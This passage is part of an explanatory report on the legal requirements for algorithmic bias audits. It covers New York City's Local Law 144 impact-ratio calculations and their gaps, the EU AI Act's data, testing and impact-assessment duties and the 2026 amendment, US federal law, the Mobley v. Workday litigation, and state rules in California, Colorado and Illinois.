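After ending the pilot, Amsterdam went back to having caseworkers do its welfare checks, although the city had found in its own analysis that their decisions were biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, pointed out that going back to caseworkers was also a decision. The city promised a report on human bias in the process but had postponed it several times by the time of the journalists' investigation in 2025.

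## What the law requires auditors to check

Amsterdam chose to test its welfare model, and pymetrics paid for an audit that no law required at the time. Some laws now require checks, but none of the laws discussed below requires all three stages.

| Law | Stage it requires | Who does the work | What compliance shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Black-box testing, by sex and race only | An independent auditor, every year | An auditor calculated the ratios and the employer published them, whatever they were |
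| EU AI Act, duties of a system's maker | Training data review and testing | The maker, for hiring systems | The maker has judged that its own system meets the rules |
| EU AI Act, fundamental-rights impact assessment | A written account of likely harms, with no simulation | Public bodies and some private users | The user has described the risks and its plans for them |
| US federal discrimination law | None | Nobody, unless someone sues or investigates | There is no pass to obtain |
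| California employment rules | None, though testing can count as evidence | The employer, if it chooses | The employer may have a stronger defence in court |

### New York City's calculation

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* forbids employers from using an automated tool to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. If the tool selects people or sorts them into classes, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

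If the tool gives scores, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants and then calculates, for each group:

scoring rate = people in the group who score above the median ÷ people in the group

The impact ratio is each group's scoring rate, the share of its members who score above the median, divided by the highest group's rate. In one of the city's own examples, a tool scores 168 people for "culture fit". Hispanic men have the highest rate, at 75%, and Asian women have a rate of 25%, so their impact ratio is 0.33. The auditor does not have to calculate whether chance could explain the gap, although the example has only 12 Asian women and 16 Hispanic men. The employer could publish the ratio and go on using the tool, because the law sets no minimum, but applicants could still sue under discrimination law.

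The median is also a poor guide when recruiters interview only the highest scorers. Here is an invented example with 200 applicants:

| | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 | |
| Score above the median | 50 | 50 | 1.00 |
| Score in the top 20 and get an interview | 16 | 4 | 0.25 |

An audit of the scores would report perfect equality.

The auditor may leave out the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must explain why and still publish the category's size and rate. In another of the city's examples, with 2,571 applicants, the only ratio below 0.8 is for a group of 17 Native American women, so the auditor could omit it. Omitting it is statistically reasonable, since selecting one more of these women would raise the ratio from 0.79 to 0.90, but it means the law gives the smallest groups little protection.

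### Whose data the auditor uses

The auditor normally uses records of the tool's real decisions, which a vendor may pool from many employers. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it has contributed its own records or has never used the tool. The rule doesn't require separate results for each employer or each job, so one employer's results can disappear into the total, as in these invented figures:

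| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other employers | 2,000 of 4,000 | 1,800 of 4,000 | 0.90 |
| This employer | 100 of 200 | 50 of 200 | 0.50 |
| Pooled audit | 2,100 of 4,200 | 1,850 of 4,200 | 0.88 |

This employer selects Group B at half the rate of Group A but may publish a ratio of 0.88. The pymetrics data showed the same problem with pooling jobs.

If there are too few real decisions for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use other data but must explain how they were obtained. The rule does not define "statistically significant", a term statisticians apply to differences between groups rather than to audits. An auditor may also exclude some records, such as those from a particular period, if the published summary discloses the choice, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. The research institute Data &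 Society took a stricter view of the law's purpose in its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, which described the law as making employers account for how their systems treat the actual population of job seekers.

An independent auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must have no job with or financial interest in the employer or vendor. In practice the auditor can still be a contracted one, since the rule doesn't mention audit fees and, in one of the city's examples, the vendor gives the auditor the data at the employer's request.

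### What the employer publishes, and what the law omits

Before using the tool, the employer must post on its website the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each category, the rates and ratios, and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. At least ten business days beforehand, it must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will use the tool and what characteristics the tool will assess.

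In this notice, the employer must explain how to request another selection process, if one is available, but need not provide one. Law firms sometimes overstate this as a right to opt out.

The required calculation does not cover age or disability. The auditor does not have to examine the training data, look for proxies, check whether the scores predict job performance, or find out what happens to rejected applicants, so a tool trained on a bad label can comply fully.

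### What employers and the city did

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search for the required documents from 391 employers, as a job applicant would. The students found audit results from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%).

The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it applies only if an employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a score and an interview equal weight is exempt. Outsiders cannot see how an employer weighs them, so a missing audit could mean either an exemption or a violation, which Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8, which might mean that the tools were fair, or that employers with worse results decided the law did not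 apply to them.

The New York State Comptroller then audited the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department relied on complaints, but 75% of the staff's test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department.

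The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of tools where appropriate. By November 2026 it also had more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and a commissioner who has made algorithmic decisions a priority, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). Stronger enforcement would mean more published audits, but it would not change what auditors must calculate.

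### The EU's duties on data and testing

The EU's AI Act covers more of the life cycle, but its main duties do not yet apply to hiring. These duties concern "high-risk" uses, which include CV-sorting software, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The Act calls an organisation that uses the system a deployer.

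Article 10 requires a provider that trains a model to do much of the work of a training data review. The provider must document where the data came from and why they were originally collected. It must examine them for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.

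The provider must also state its assumptions about what the data measure. This is the most useful duty for finding label bias. Under this rule, the maker of the American health program would have had to write down that it was using cost to represent a patient's need for care, and a reviewer could then have questioned that choice.

Article 9 requires the provider to test the system before release against measures and thresholds set in advance. This prevents the provider from choosing a flattering measure afterwards, but the provider still chooses them, and the Act names no fairness measure or minimum ratio. If a system continues to learn after release, Article 15 requires the provider to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs.

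The provider of a hiring system assesses for itself whether it has met these duties. Among the listed high-risk uses, only biometric systems may need an outside body's assessment. Most of the resulting documents go to regulators on request, not to the public, so an applicant in Paris may learn less about a hiring tool's selection rates than one in New York.

### Using sensitive data to look for bias

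An auditor cannot compare ethnic groups without data on ethnicity, which EU privacy law treats as a special category along with health, religion and sexual orientation. (Sex and age are not special categories.) The AI Act originally gave only providers of high-risk systems specific permission to use such data to detect bias. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted in July 2026, moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to other AI systems. All of these conditions apply:

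- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The organisation limits re-use of the data and protects them, for instance by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or has access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
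- Its records explain why it needed the data.

The EU's data protection bodies had recommended limiting such use to what is "strictly necessary", as the National Law Review reports, and the final text does so. However, some of the conditions could hinder an auditor. Synthetic data can hide a disparity, as in the example of the managers and clerks, so a company that tries it first may wrongly conclude it has no bias to correct. The ban on access by other parties might keep out an external auditor, who would then have to send code for the company to run, as the journalists did in Amsterdam. Deleting the data also makes the test harder to repeat.

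For deployers and for systems that are not high-risk, Article 4a permits these checks without requiring them.

### The fundamental-rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring the third stage, impact simulation. Before first using a high-risk system, certain deployers must describe how and how often they will use it, which groups it is likely to affect, what harms those groups could suffer, how people will oversee it, and what the deployer will do if the harms occur. They must then notify the regulator of the results.

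The Act does not require a simulation, a numerical estimate or a comparison with the previous system. A deployer could write that a tool "may disadvantage single parents" without estimating how many it would affect. Amsterdam would probably have had to prepare an assessment for its welfare model, but could have completed it without testing the model's projected savings.

The duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and users of systems for credit scoring and for pricing life or health insurance. A private company that uses a hiring tool for its own vacancies is usually exempt.

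### What the 2026 amendment changed

| | Original Act | After the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Start date for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Provider's duty to examine training data for bias | Required | Still required |
| Who may use sensitive data to detect bias | Providers of high-risk systems | Also deployers, and providers of other AI systems |
| Fundamental-rights impact assessment | Complements any data protection assessment | May refer to that assessment or include parts of it |

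The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, confirms the new date and gives missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. A provider that follows an official EU standard is presumed to have met the corresponding duties. By October 2026 the only such standard for high-risk systems covered quality management, so providers still had no official standard for deciding how much bias testing is enough.

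Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendment mostly bought time. Raposo objects that the high-risk rules demand too much, but the point about time also holds for people who want stronger rules. Until December 2027, a European employer can use a hiring tool whose maker has done none of this work, though existing discrimination and privacy law still applies.

### Federal law in the United States

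US federal law does not require employers to audit their hiring tools, but it makes them liable for discrimination, which gives them a reason to check for it. In April 2025 President Trump weakened that reason by ordering the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports.

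The order binds federal agencies but cannot repeal the Civil Rights Act, in which Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law. Applicants can still sue, but they now get little federal help and rarely have the records that would show how a tool treated each group.

### Mobley v. Workday

In the leading case, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023 after more than 100 unsuccessful applications to employers that used its tools. Some rejections came within hours. The plaintiffs argue that the mention of Morehouse College on his résumé could have revealed his race. Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but let the disparate-impact claims proceed, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

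In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join a collective age claim. In June 2026 Lin ruled that California law could apply to applicants outside the state, because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. Lin also let the plaintiffs argue that the software uses employment gaps as a proxy for disability. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) quotes Workday's reply that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits". That reply would answer a claim of disparate treatment but not one about proxies, because an employment gap can look like a fact about qualifications.

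In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to certify wider classes, covering race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked the court to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the company's arguments, several of which concern evidence that an auditor would also need:

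- There is no evidence that the tools scored or ranked most of the people in the collective.
- Recruiters and hiring managers at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court could only judge job by job whether Workday acted as the employer's agent.
- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data that Workday handed over do not include it.
- Applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not.

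The last comparison is weak evidence for either side. Workday's customers received over 356 million applications in 2024 and made over 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. Most applicants would therefore report rejection or silence whether or not a feature had substantially reduced one group's chances. A useful comparison would need selection rates by age at both sets of employers.

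The missing age data is a more serious problem. An audit under New York's law would not have supplied it, because these audits cover only sex and race. The legal basis of the age claim is also in dispute. According to HR Dive, two federal appeals courts have held that the age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact, but a California federal court held in 2017 that it does.

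Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminated against anyone.

### State rules

Since October 2025, regulations from California's Civil Rights Council have explicitly applied the state's employment discrimination law to automated systems. They do not require an audit, but a court may consider whether an employer tested for bias, how good and how recent the testing was, and what the employer did about the results. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years, which would help an auditor or a plaintiff reconstruct what a tool did. Separate privacy regulations give people rights to notice and information about some automated decisions, with compliance due from January 2027.

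Colorado enacted a broader law in 2024. As passed, it required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and most deployers to assess the impact of high-risk systems every year. Legislators later postponed its start from February to June 2026 while they argued over its content, so auditors should check the current text.

Illinois has prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment since January 2026 and requires employers to tell people when they use it, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026).

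### The dispute over narrow measures

Supporters of a narrow requirement can point out that reviewers can check whether a company has met it. New York's rule lists what each summary must contain, which allowed the Comptroller's staff to find problems that the city had missed. It would be much harder to decide whether a European provider had examined its data enough, and two competent reviewers might disagree. A fixed calculation also stops a company from choosing whichever measure makes its tool look best, and a small employer can afford it. New York also requires results for combinations of race and sex, which the voluntary audit of pymetrics left out.

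Critics reply that a system can satisfy the requirement while the disadvantage continues, as the pymetrics records show. A published ratio may do harm if employers and applicants take it to mean that nobody needs to look further. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) reviewed audits conducted under the New York law and identified problems with its measures, the groups it covers and the reliability of the data. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino also built a tool that helps employers comply, so they have a commercial interest in the subject, but the worked examples above support their concern about measures.

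The critics are right about New York's test, but many of its faults come from the data and cut-off it uses. The city could require the same ratio for each employer and each large job, calculated at the score applicants need to get an interview, which would be just as easy to check. It could also require any employer that uses a scoring tool but claims an exemption to publish its reasons, so that a missing audit would no longer be ambiguous.

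Selection rates don't show whether a model was trained on a bad label or whether qualified people have stopped applying. Legislators could address both problems by requiring companies to publish information such as the outcome the model predicts (its label), the source of its training data and the number of applicants from each group over time. An inspector can check whether a company has published this information far more easily than whether it has thought hard enough about bias.
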